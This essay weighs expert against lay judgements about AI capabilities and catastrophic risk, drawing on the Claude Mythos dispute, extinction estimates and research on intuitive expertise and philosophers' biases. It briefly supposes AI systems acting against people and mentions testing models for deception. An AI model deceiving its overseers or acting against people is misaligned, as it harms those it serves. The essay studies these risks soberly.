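# How far expert judgements about AI capabilities and risks should outweigh lay judgements

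## The question and the terms it needs

Expert judgements about artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates, by people who build or study AI systems, of what those systems can do, what later ones will do, and how much harm they may cause. Journalists, politicians and members of the public hold views on the same matters, and these often conflict with the experts' views. Anyone who has to act on one view or the other must decide how much more the experts' judgement should count. Psychologists have studied this general problem for decades, in medicine, finance, chess and weather forecasting. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015), a review of that research, reports a consensus that expert skill in judgement is real but emerges only under certain conditions. An AI researcher may meet those conditions for some kinds of question but not for others.

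### A disagreement about Claude Mythos

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic postponed the general release of a new model, Claude Mythos, saying that its coding skill could make it a weapon for hackers. It gave selected partner organisations a restricted preview. The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026) describes the reaction as a mix of alarm and scepticism. Thomas Friedman, a New York Times columnist with no background in AI research, responded with a column on the day of the announcement. Gary Marcus's *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, published the next day, summarises the column as worrying that kids might accidentally blow up the power grid. Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has studied AI for decades and once founded a machine-learning company.

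Marcus objected that Anthropic had given the model an easier job than real hackers face, because the testers had switched off "sandboxing", the isolation that stops a flaw in one program from exposing the rest of the machine. He added that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only "incrementally better than previous recent models". Further support came from Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, who describes an experiment by the security researcher Stanislav Fort. Fort gave eight existing models the chance to find a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a showpiece, and all eight found it. (Fort already knew that the flaw was there, which Mythos did not.)

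Friedman's worry about children and the power grid contains several claims, and Marcus's objections apply to some more than others. His point about sandboxing concerns what Mythos can do now. His point about open-weight models bears on two separate questions. It makes Mythos less special, which weakens the case for alarm over this one system, but it also means that a teenager with a laptop is closer to having such a tool, which strengthens the case for alarm over AI in general.

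### Four questions

Disputes of this sort usually run together four things:

- **Present capability:** what can the system do now?
- **Future capability:** what will AI be able to do by a given date?
- **Danger:** how likely is AI to cause a catastrophe?
- **Acceptable risk:** how large a chance of catastrophe should anyone run, and for what benefit?

Questions about present capability are the easiest to settle because someone can run a test, though Mythos shows how much people can still argue over the test's design. Settling questions about future capability means waiting. People confuse danger with acceptable risk more than any other pair, and two exchanges from autumn 2026 show how.

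In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning about the race to build superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), then put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. When reporters asked President Trump whether he had concerns about extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any" (Constantin, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, 2026). He and Hubinger disagree about how dangerous AI is, but Trump also said that his worry was losing the AI race to China, which is a claim about which risk to take. Someone could accept Hubinger's figure and still side with Trump if they thought defeat by China was more likely or worse. A person who put the risk of extinction at only 1% could also want to stop AI development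 immediately, because a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths.

The other exchange came in October, when Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, Moreno cited Hubinger's estimate along with a 25% chance, attributed to Amodei, of AI going "really, really badly". He then asked how the company could invite Americans to invest their savings in a product that it said might lead to their extinction. That is a fair question whether the chance is 25%, 10% or 2%, and no forecast answers it. The two percentages also measure different things. Hubinger's is the chance that every human dies within ten years, while Amodei's, as Moreno quotes it, has no date and covers any very bad outcome. Judgements of danger can be compared only if each specifies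 an event and a deadline.

### Why skill at one question may not carry over

According to Larrick and Feiler, one of the main findings of research on expertise is that superior performance in one domain transfers little to others. Being able to escape checkmate, for example, does not help anyone detect fraud. Even within one profession, experts can do well at one task and badly at another that uses the same knowledge, because only the first is predictable. A financial analyst can say what a company's stock is worth, because earnings and a few other cues fix the value fairly well, but cannot reliably say which way the price will move. Similarly, sports experts set accurate point spreads for football games but fail to predict which teams will beat the spread.

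An AI researcher who goes from assessing present capability to predicting future capability takes a similar step. The parallel is imperfect, though. Share prices are hard to predict largely because traders have already acted on whatever the public knows, and nothing comparable cancels out the trends in AI, so future capability may be considerably more predictable than the stock market. Knowing today's systems well doesn't show that AI researchers can predict future ones, so their skill at prediction should be judged by their past forecasts.

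A judgement about danger depends on more steps. In September, besides giving the 10% estimate, Hubinger said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems (Fortune, 2026). As head of the company's alignment science team, he is about as well placed as anyone to know that. The 10% also depends on whether some company builds such a system within the decade, whether the system acts against people, whether anyone stops it in time, and whether everyone dies as a result. Those steps involve politics, security and the behaviour of institutions as well as machine learning. It would be reasonable to accept Hubinger's statement about the missing plan almost without question and to give the percentage less weight, though still some, since the missing plan is part of the case for it.

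Experts can supply facts that help people decide how much risk is acceptable. But whether to accept a chance of disaster in exchange for cheaper medicine or a lead over China also depends on what people value and on who would bear the loss, and training in computer science gives no special insight into either.

Eminence in one field does little to make someone an expert in another. In 2026 the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that the chatbot Claude was probably conscious. A critical reply, *Richard Dawkins Discovers AI and Philosophy* (2026), describes the article as the work of a deep thinker on a topic where "he lacks specific expertise". Dawkins is a layperson on AI, but the question also concerns the nature of consciousness, on which most AI engineers are laypeople too.

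### Experts, snap judgements and deference

An *AI expert* is someone with research training or professional experience in AI. A *lay judgement* is one by a person who has neither. These definitions depend on background, not accuracy. Larrick and Feiler use a stricter definition of expertise from the psychologist Anders Ericsson, which is domain-specific knowledge, acquired through experience or training, "that leads to superior, reproducible performance". They have good reason to include performance, because an astrologer can reason fluently and consistently about the stars and still predict nothing, and people's claims to expertise correlate only modestly with how well they later perform.

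If we counted only people with a proven record as experts, though, experts would be more accurate than others by definition, and we couldn't learn whether a career in machine learning makes a person better at forecasting it. The looser definition also matches what a newspaper reader can see, such as a job title and perhaps a list of papers.

A *snap judgement*, or intuition, is one that comes to mind quickly, without steps that the person could set out. Its speed is a poor guide to its quality. An experienced driver checks the blind spot without deliberating, having first learned to do it slowly and by instruction. A first impression of a chatbot comes just as fast, but it lacks the driver's history of practice on a predictable task where mistakes were corrected quickly.

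*Deference* means adopting another person's judgement, or moving towards it, because of who holds it. A reader who follows Marcus's argument about sandboxing and finds it sound has been persuaded, while one who can't follow it but accepts it on the grounds that Marcus knows AI and Friedman does not is deferring. Most people's opinions on technical subjects mix the two, and there is nothing wrong with that. But in the Mythos affair, readers could defer to more than one group of experts. Anthropic's staff, who first raised the alarm, are AI experts too. Friedman's column came out on the day of their announcement, so he was presumably relying on their account. If so, the disagreement was between two groups of experts, and Friedman sided with one of them.

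### Whom the studies call experts

Researchers who compare expert and lay opinion draw their experts from quite different populations.

Researchers who publish machine-learning papers are the easiest experts to find, since conferences list them. They know how the methods work, often within a narrow specialty. Staff at frontier companies, which train the most capable models, see systems before release, but their jobs and sometimes the value of their shares depend on those systems. Fortune reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 of them, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Their testimony deserves serious weight, but signing was voluntary, so we cannot infer what the typical employee thinks from the number of signatures.

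AI safety specialists study how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. They have thought about catastrophe the longest, and many entered the field because they already feared one. The groups overlap; Hubinger, for example, is a safety specialist at a frontier company. Economists and policy researchers know about labour markets, regulation and the spread of earlier technologies, but may never have trained a model.

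Some studies pool these groups. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a series of monthly surveys, counts computer scientists, economists and technologists as experts. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, lists AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers among the people the institute asks. A median from such a panel is informative, but headlines tend to misreport it as the opinion of "AI researchers".

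The panel includes a separate group of *superforecasters*, generalists whom researchers selected for unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. Most have no training in AI, so their views on it are lay judgements by the definition above, though not typical ones. Comparing their predictions about AI with those of AI researchers shows whether skill at prediction counts for more than knowledge of the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in 2026 the panel put questions about AI's long-term capabilities and impact to experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

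Many opinion surveys measure how people feel about AI rather than what they judge to be true. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. eWeek reported that 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. Because excitement is not a prediction, no later event could show either group to be correct.

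### Calibration and the Brier score

When people do make predictions, there are standard ways to score them. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Larrick and Feiler cite a 1970s study of meteorologists in which it rained 90% of the time when the forecast gave a 90% chance of rain. Most people are typically right only about 70% of the time when they are 90% confident of a prediction.

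The *Brier score*, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures accuracy more broadly. Write each forecast as a number between 0 and 1, and each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Subtract one from the other, square the gap, and average over all the forecasts. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and lower is better. (Some authors add the gaps for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every figure.)

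Suppose that four people each forecast the same ten events, of which seven then happen:

| Forecast | Sum of squared gaps | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 = 2.50 | 0.25 |
| 50% for all ten | 10 × 0.25 = 2.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% for all ten | 7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49 = 2.10 | 0.21 |
| 90% for the seven that happen, 10% for the other three | 10 × 0.01 = 0.10 | 0.01 |

The top row shows an ordinary overconfident person, who is right 70% of the time when 90% confident. That person scores as badly as someone who answers fifty-fifty to everything. The forecaster in the third row is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one event from another, so the calibration helps their score only a little. The forecaster in the last row is slightly underconfident but scores far better, because knowing *which* events will happen improves the score. Experts ought to be better at this.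 Scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions, since anyone can do well on easy ones.

This method cannot properly test a single forecast of extinction. Suppose one person gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade and another gives it no chance. Their forecasts can be scored only if people survive the decade, in which case they score 0.01 and 0, so the second person does better. That would happen nine times in ten even if 10% were exactly right.

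### Three meanings of "outweigh"

To say that an expert's judgement should outweigh a layperson's can mean three different things.

Saying that expert judgement outweighs lay judgement can mean that it gets more weight in an average. A reader who puts the probability of some danger at 2%, and learns that an expert puts it at 10%, might give the expert's estimate three quarters of the weight and end up at 8%. This makes sense when the reader may know something the expert does not. For example, a nurse who uses a diagnostic system every day may know how it fails on the ward.

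It can also mean complete replacement, where the reader drops the 2% and adopts the 10%. The argument for this is that if the expert has considered everything the reader knows, the reader's estimate adds only error. People rightly treat a pharmacist's answer about two drugs this way. Replacement becomes a problem when experts disagree, because the layperson must then choose between Marcus and Anthropic, and that choice is itself a lay judgement.

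The remaining meaning is authority over a decision, which concerns power more than belief. Anthropic exercised this authority when it decided who could use Mythos. Trump has a great deal of it without being an AI expert. The employees who signed the July letter had expertise and asked an elected government to act, which suggests that they too saw a difference between knowing about a risk and having the right to decide what to do about it. A voter can accept Hubinger's 10% figure and still deny that Hubinger or Anthropic should decide whether the rest of the world runs that risk.

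## How practice and feedback make a snap judgement reliable

People with long experience of a job often know the answer before they can say why. According to psychologists, this can happen when someone sees many cases of the same kind and finds out how each one ended. Over time the person comes to associate certain features with certain endings, usually without noticing. When a new case has those features, they recognise it as a familiar kind, and the judgement that fitted the earlier cases comes to mind without any reasoning.

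### Recognition in chess and firefighting

Much of the evidence for this account comes from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider no more moves than weaker players. They think of good moves straight away, while weaker players spend a lot of time working out the consequences of bad ones.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed chess positions to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds each, and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. On middle-game positions from real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage vanished, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

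Chase and Simon argued that the master, like everyone else, could hold only about five items in mind at once, but that his items were bigger. Four or five pieces that often stand together, such as a castled king behind its pawns, counted as one item. He was not relying on memories of particular games. In a follow-up test, he recognised four of nine positions from games he knew, but recalled them hardly better than the other five (83% of the pieces against 79%).

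Chess experts keep a small advantage on random boards, contrary to the textbook version of this result, in which they lose it entirely. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest players recalled more of the random boards than the weakest in 12 of them. Players rated 400 points higher recalled about one more piece on a random board, compared with about five more on a real one. Masters know so many patterns that a few probably appear by chance even on a random board.

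Remembering a board is not the same as playing well, and Larrick and Feiler treat the memory as a by-product of understanding how games unfold. But the master knew just as much about chess when he looked at the shuffled boards, and most of that knowledge didn't help him remember them.

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 firefighters, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about a difficult fire each had commanded. The interviews covered 156 points at which the commander could have acted differently. Fewer than 12% of these showed any sign that the commander had compared two options. At over 80%, the commander had recognised a familiar type of situation and done what that type usually calls for.

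The interviews are good evidence of how commanders decide, but weaker evidence that they decide well, because they could not show whether a slower method would have saved more buildings. People are also often poor at reporting their own thinking, especially months later. To guard against hearing only what it hoped to hear, Klein's team first asked whether commanders had deliberately compared options, and looked for other explanations only when it found no sign of this.

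### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Gary Klein spent much of his career defending expert intuition, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his showing how intuition goes wrong. They expected to disagree on many issues but found that they mostly agreed. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they explain that their attitudes differed because the two sides had studied different people.

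Besides the firefighters, Klein's side cited nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew, so researchers asked them about particular babies and listed the signs they relied on. Some of these signs were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

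As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman had interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain about each new candidate. He had also read Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but predicted better in almost every case.

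Kahneman and Klein agreed that an intuition can be skilled only under two conditions. The environment must contain *valid cues*, which are observable features that reliably go with the outcome. The person must also have had a real chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear *feedback*. How much practice is needed depends on the task. By one estimate, a chess master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade to acquire, whereas a small child learns to tell dogs from cats from far fewer examples. The cues need not be perfect. A good poker player loses many hands, but the player's skill at spotting favourable bets shows over time.

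A situation can contain valid cues that people have had no chance to learn. Firefighters in a skyscraper whose heat shielding has suffered unexpected damage, for example, may be surrounded by signs of danger they have never learned to recognise. Kahneman and Klein think that long-term political forecasting fails because there are no valid cues to learn. They point to Philip Tetlock's long study of expert forecasters, who predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did, and conclude that the task is impossible.

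The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because experts would also have failed if valid cues existed but feedback came too late and too rarely for anyone to learn them. This matters for AI because checking experts' judgements against outcomes could improve later judgements only if the field has valid cues to learn.

People can't use their confidence to tell a skilled intuition from a guess, because the two feel the same. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. The answer is 5 cents, but about half of the students tested at universities such as MIT and Harvard got it wrong, as did up to 90% at less selective ones. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, so several weak clues that repeat one another can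 make people very confident.

People also answer an easier question than the one they were asked. When they are told that a student named Julie could read fluently at four, they guess that her university grades are about as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only loosely related. Someone who is asked how dangerous an AI system is may instead report how unsettling a conversation with it was.

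Testing experts by asking for their reasons can backfire, as the nurses show. In a study of skin diagnosis that Larrick and Feiler describe, trainees did better if they read a list of the visible features before looking at the photograph, but dermatologists and family doctors did worse. *In decision-making, it might be worth trusting your gut* (Medical Xpress, 2012) reports two Rice University studies in which experts outperformed novices when they decided intuitively but not when they decided analytically. An expert who can't explain a hunch may therefore still deserve to be believed if both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions hold, but there is little reason to trust the hunch if they don't.

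### Professions with and without reliable experts

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts' competence because they had studied different jobs. Those who found experts lacking had mostly studied fields such as clinical psychology, where experts judge human behaviour, while those who found them competent had concentrated on fields such as physics, where the subject matter is stable.

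Kahneman and Klein summarise James Shanteau's survey of the professions, which found real expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, grain inspectors and insurance analysts, among others. He found poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Prestige had little to do with performance, since grain inspectors did better than court judges. The successful professions tended to have predictable outcomes, plenty of practice and good feedback.

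AI researchers don't fit neatly into either group. They can inspect and repeat a training run, the process in which a model learns from data, much as a grain inspector can take another sample. But estimating the chance of a catastrophe, which depends partly on politics, is more like an intelligence analyst's work.

Three professions (nurses, physicians and auditors) appeared in both of Shanteau's groups. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise*, meaning skill in some of a profession's tasks and none in others, and they believe it is the norm.

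Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature and rain better than they predict hail, though they use the same training for both. A forecaster who predicts rain finds out within a day whether it fell, and does this daily for years. Hail is much rarer, so forecasters have fewer cases to learn from. A forecaster's record on rain therefore doesn't show how reliable their hail warnings are.

Experts can misjudge the limits of their own skill. Kahneman suspects that professionals become confident because they get good feedback on their short-term judgements, then carry that confidence over to long-term judgements, where failures emerge late and are ambiguous. The experts Klein studied seemed less prone to this. Engineers and weather forecasters, for instance, typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence.

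### Kind and wicked learning environments

Feedback can also be quick and plentiful but misleading. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor in New York who was famous for spotting typhoid before the symptoms appeared. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands in between, so he was giving them typhoid himself. The ones he picked out always fell ill, which seemed to confirm his judgement.

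Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment *kind* if feedback is accurate and plentiful and the cases people learn from match the ones they will later judge. In a *wicked* environment, the feedback is missing or misleading, or the cases don't match. Hogarth and colleagues give the example of a manager who hires only applicants with high scores on a test. The manager never sees how the low scorers would have done, so cannot know whether the test works. If the new recruits also get excellent mentors, they will do well and the test will look better than it is.

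Wicked environments are worse than merely unpredictable ones. Practice doesn't make anyone better at calling coin flips, but Hogarth (2002) points out in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition* that people in a wicked environment can learn to be confident in responses that are quite inaccurate.

### Five judgements about AI

AI work includes judgements from nearly every part of this range. The entries below are rough estimates for one experienced researcher.

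| Judgement | Cues | Speed of feedback | Past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging a training run | Error curves, sudden instability, samples of output | Minutes to days | Hundreds or thousands of small runs, but few very large ones |
| Guessing which method will win | Results at small scale, resemblance to earlier successes | Days to months for one experiment, years for the whole field | Dozens to hundreds |
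| Judging what a new model can do | Test scores, trial answers, what its predecessors could do | Seconds to hours for one task, months for the full range | Thousands of tasks, but only dozens of models |
| Forecasting five years ahead | Trends in computing power, spending and test scores | Five years | Two to four separate periods in a career |
| Estimating the chance of catastrophe | Misbehaviour in experiments, near misses, comparisons with other technologies (nobody has checked any of these against the outcome) | None until it happens | None |

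Of the work AI researchers do, debugging is the most like firefighting. Suppose a researcher glances at an error curve and says that training is adjusting the model in steps that are too large. The researcher has probably seen similar curves many times, and can check the diagnosis by changing the setting and running the job again. A layperson who disagreed would have no good reason to keep disagreeing. The largest runs are an exception, because they cost so much that few people have seen more than a handful, and some of their faults may never appear in smaller runs.

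Guessing which method will win looks similar but is partly wicked. A laboratory gives its favourite ideas the most computing power and the best engineers, which makes them more likely to succeed, as the mentors did for the manager's recruits. It may never try the ideas it rejects. A senior researcher can therefore build a long record of good hunches that their own influence helped to make true. Testing how good the hunches are would require predictions about experiments that will go ahead whatever the researcher thinks of them.

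The two conditions concern practice rather than job titles, and people outside the field can get much of the useful feedback on a new model. A lawyer who uses a chatbot to draft contracts all day, and corrects its mistakes, may be better than most AI researchers at predicting when it will get a contract wrong. But the lawyer learns this only by being able to spot a bad contract, whereas a casual user who can't check the answers mostly learns that they sound good.

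Forecasting five years ahead gives far less opportunity to learn, but pooling experience could help. Larrick and Feiler note that medical students start with lessons from thousands of past studies and only then learn from their own patients. AI forecasters could learn from one another's mistakes in the same way, if they write their forecasts down precisely enough to score.

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody has recognised one from its early signs. An estimate such as Hubinger's therefore can't, as a whole, draw on the kind of skill the neonatal nurses had, though some of the judgements behind it can. A researcher who has tested many models for deception may spot it quickly in the next one, and that observation deserves weight. Researchers get far less practice at the other steps in the estimate.

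### When old cues stop working

One objection to giving AI experts credit for any of this practice is that AI, unlike the rules of chess, changes so fast that old cues may be useless. A few years ago, many people learned to spot AI-generated pictures by the malformed hands. Newer image generators draw hands well, so anyone who still relies on that cue will take fakes for photographs. Similarly, a researcher whose sense of what language models can't do dates from 2023 will badly underrate the models of 2026.

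A researcher with outdated cues resembles the chess master with a shuffled board, but may be worse off, because the researcher may not notice anything wrong. Chase and Simon's master at least recognised that some positions were strange, and complained that they looked "unreasonable".

The usual reply is that some regularities have lasted. Over several generations of language models, the average error in predicting text has fallen smoothly as developers added computing power and data. Hogarth and colleagues allow for such cases, saying that a changing environment can still be kind if people can learn the pattern of change from experience, as they do with the seasons.

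This reply is fair, but it supports expert intuition less than it seems to. A smooth fall in average error is a poor guide to which new tasks the next model will manage, and that is usually what people want to know. The trend is also public, so anyone who can read a graph can extend it without a researcher's years of practice.

A formula may do better than the researcher's impression. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared clinicians' judgements with mechanical ones. The mechanical judgements were better in 63 studies, about equal in 65, and worse in eight. A formula has a large advantage when cues are weak because it uses them the same way every time. So if an expert's forecast rests on a steady trend, most of the credit for its accuracy should go to the trend rather than to the expert's judgement.

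Rapid change also does less harm to people's judgement when they can relearn quickly. Suppose a cue stays useful for two years. Someone who debugs training runs will see it work hundreds of times, and will find out within days when it fails. Someone who makes five-year forecasts won't see how even one turns out before the cue stops being useful. So the pace of change is a weak reason to doubt a researcher's diagnosis of a failing training run, but a strong one to doubt the same researcher's hunch about what AI will be able to do in 2031.

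## What theory adds to an expert's intuition

Experts have studied theories as well as cases, and a theory can change how a case strikes someone before they reason about it. A true theory may make their snap judgements more accurate even where nobody gets feedback, which would help with questions such as how dangerous AI is. But a false theory will also make cases seem to fit it. Linguists and philosophers have argued for years about whether theory improves or biases intuitions in their own fields, and some philosophers have tested this by running experiments on their colleagues.

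### Linguists' judgements about sentences

Linguists test theories of grammar partly by asking whether a sentence sounds right. Most English speakers who read "The horse raced past the barn fell" for the first time think something is wrong with it. A linguist recognises that it has the same structure as "The horse ridden past the barn fell" and knows that it is grammatical. (It means that the horse that someone raced past the barn fell.) With practice, the linguist may see this at a glance.

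Many linguists believe that a speaker's intuitions about sentences come straight from unconscious mastery of the language. The philosopher Michael Devitt (2014) rejects this view, which he calls "voice of competence", in *Linguistic Intuitions and Cognitive Penetrability*. He argues that these intuitions are *theory-laden*, meaning that they draw on what the person already believes about language. Ordinary speakers get those beliefs from what Devitt calls "years of empirical folk linguistics". Linguists have better theories, so he concludes that their intuitions are often better too.

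But linguists also use these intuitions as evidence for the theories. A linguist whose theory rules out a construction may start to hear examples of it as wrong, and then count that reaction as evidence for the theory. Asking more linguists won't correct this if they all learned the same theory. Ordinary speakers know less about grammar, but their reactions don't depend on the theory being tested.

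Machery (2012) accepts that linguists know more about language than laypeople do, but thinks that many of their intuitions are probably unaffected by that knowledge, as people's intuitions about statistics are by what they know of statistics. A gambler can understand that coin tosses are independent and still feel that tails is due. If Machery is right, theory often neither improves nor distorts an expert's intuitions.

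Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, describes an experiment in which Machery also compared the intuitions of several groups. It used a story by the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which the mathematician Kurt Gödel stole his famous theorem from an unknown man called Schmidt. The question was whether someone who knows Gödel only as the man who proved the theorem is talking about the thief or about Schmidt when they use the name "Gödel". Kripke's answer is the thief. About 84% of philosophers of language agreed, as did 77% of laypeople, a difference that could easily be chance. But groups of language experts differed significantly from one another. If the question has a right answer, some kinds of training must either have moved people away from it or attracted people who already leaned the wrong way.

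### The expertise defence

Philosophers also test theories against intuitions. Suppose a woman glances at a clock that shows three. It is three, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, yet most philosophers would say she doesn't *know* the time. In 1963 Edmund Gettier used two cases of this kind to attack the view that knowledge is justified true belief, and most of his profession abandoned it.

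From 2001 onwards, researchers who put such cases to laypeople found that the answers varied with things that shouldn't matter, such as the person's cultural background or which case came first. (The finding about culture has fared badly. Horvath cites later work in which a clear majority of laypeople, across cultures and languages, agreed with philosophers about Gettier's cases.)

Kirk Ludwig, Timothy Williamson and others replied that the researchers had asked the wrong people, mostly American undergraduates. Physicists don't revise their theories because students have mistaken hunches about falling bodies. Ludwig argued that philosophers are more sensitive to the structure of concepts, and Williamson compared their training to that of lawyers, who learn to apply general rules to particular cases. This reply became known as the *expertise defence*.

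Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, pointed out that the defence depends on the empirical claim that philosophical training protects people from the mistakes laypeople make. They found no good reason to think that richer concepts, mastery of theories or practice with hypothetical cases would give philosophers this protection. Philosophers get plenty of practice, but they lack the feedback from which chess players learn, because nothing that happens later shows them whether the woman with the stopped clock knew the time.

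Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, argues that philosophers do get enough feedback on their intuitions. They certainly get a lot of criticism, and a colleague's objection can expose a detail they overlooked or a contradiction between two of their verdicts. But if the whole profession shares a mistake, their colleagues' feedback will reinforce it.

A University of Warsaw study gives some idea of what philosophy students learn. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One’s Intuitions?* (2023) reports that Bartosz Maćkiewicz, Katarzyna Kuś and Witold Hensel followed philosophy undergraduates for three and a half years, with cognitive science students for comparison. Every semester they asked the students to judge ten well-known cases. In one, a driver looks at a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes. At first the philosophy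 students tended to say that the driver knows it is a barn. After one semester, in which their course covered this case and one of Gettier's, they leaned towards the textbook answer that the driver doesn't know. Their answers to another case about knowledge, which their courses didn't cover, changed much less.

A general skill at judging such cases should have carried over. The researchers think it more likely that the students adopted the verdicts their teachers endorsed. But the students were undergraduates, and the comparison group had also studied some philosophy, so the result is better evidence of how intuitions begin to change than of how they develop over a career.

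Experts' intuitions don't always match the textbook verdict. In an experiment, Horvath and Wiegmann (2016) found that expert epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, on average credited people in fake-barn cases with knowledge, as laypeople did. The experts were also fairly divided. Perhaps some had reflected on what they learned as students and rejected it, or perhaps the textbooks had never described the profession's intuitions accurately. Either way, learning a standard verdict need not fix someone's intuition permanently.

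### Experiments on professional philosophers

Most philosophical cases have no agreed answer to score a philosopher against, but researchers can check whether the philosopher's answer changes when something irrelevant does.

The trolley problem is well suited to this. In one version, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone flips a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. In another, someone can save the five only by pushing a man into the boxcar's path. Philosophers disagree about whether the two acts are morally equivalent, but presumably none of them thinks the answer depends on which version they read first.

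In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which cases were presented influenced philosophers as much as it influenced other people. Their larger follow-up study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They tried to give the philosophers every advantage by using famous cases and making half the participants wait 15 seconds before answering, with instructions to think about other versions of the story and other ways of describing it.

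Overall, 24% of participants gave pushing and switching the same moral rating when the switch came first, compared with 45% when it came second. Philosophers shifted about as much as the others. Forced reflection roughly doubled the time people took but didn't reduce the effect. Specialists did no better either. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated a pair of cases alike rose from 26% to 56% when the order changed, compared with a rise from 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. (The specialists' larger shift may be chance.)

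Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested for a framing effect, a change in the answer that comes from wording alone. In one scenario, a disease is about to kill 800 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, and another has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read how many people each programme would save, and others read how many would die. In this and a similar scenario about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about saving people, but 79% chose it when the wording was about deaths. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%. Philosophers who claimed expertise on framing effects were as susceptible as the rest.

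Some of the other evidence against philosophers has not replicated. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, used a story in which a captain is about to execute twenty villagers but will free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. Among the 62 philosophers, 36% of those who imagined being the visitor thought they were morally obliged to shoot, but only 9% of those who read about a visitor named Jim thought he was. The 40 undergraduates showed the opposite pattern, at 19% and 53%. The groups were small, and a later, larger experiment found no such effect of perspective in philosophers or laypeople.

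In that experiment, described in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople on five known biases. Framing influenced both groups overall, and though the effect looked somewhat smaller among the ethicists, the difference was not statistically significant. Like Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers, the ethicists changed their answers when a scenario's description switched between lives saved and lives lost. In a simpler case, a man can distract a shark from five swimmers by making noises that will lead it to a fisherman. Laypeople's answers depended on whether the question mentioned saving the swimmers or killing the fisherman, while the ethicists' answers did not change significantly.

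Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann treat the shark result as a real advantage for the ethicists, but the evidence for it is shaky. One of them conceded in reply to Schwitzgebel that the result would no longer be statistically significant if they corrected for the number of tests. A clear effect in one group and an unclear one in the other also doesn't show that the groups differ. Nobody could have predicted that training would help with sharks but not with diseases.

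Experts' opinions may also reflect their temperament. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) tested people with verified knowledge of the debate over free will. According to Horvath, the more extraverted experts, like more extraverted laypeople, were more likely to think that free will is possible even if earlier events determine everything we do.

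### Who has to prove what

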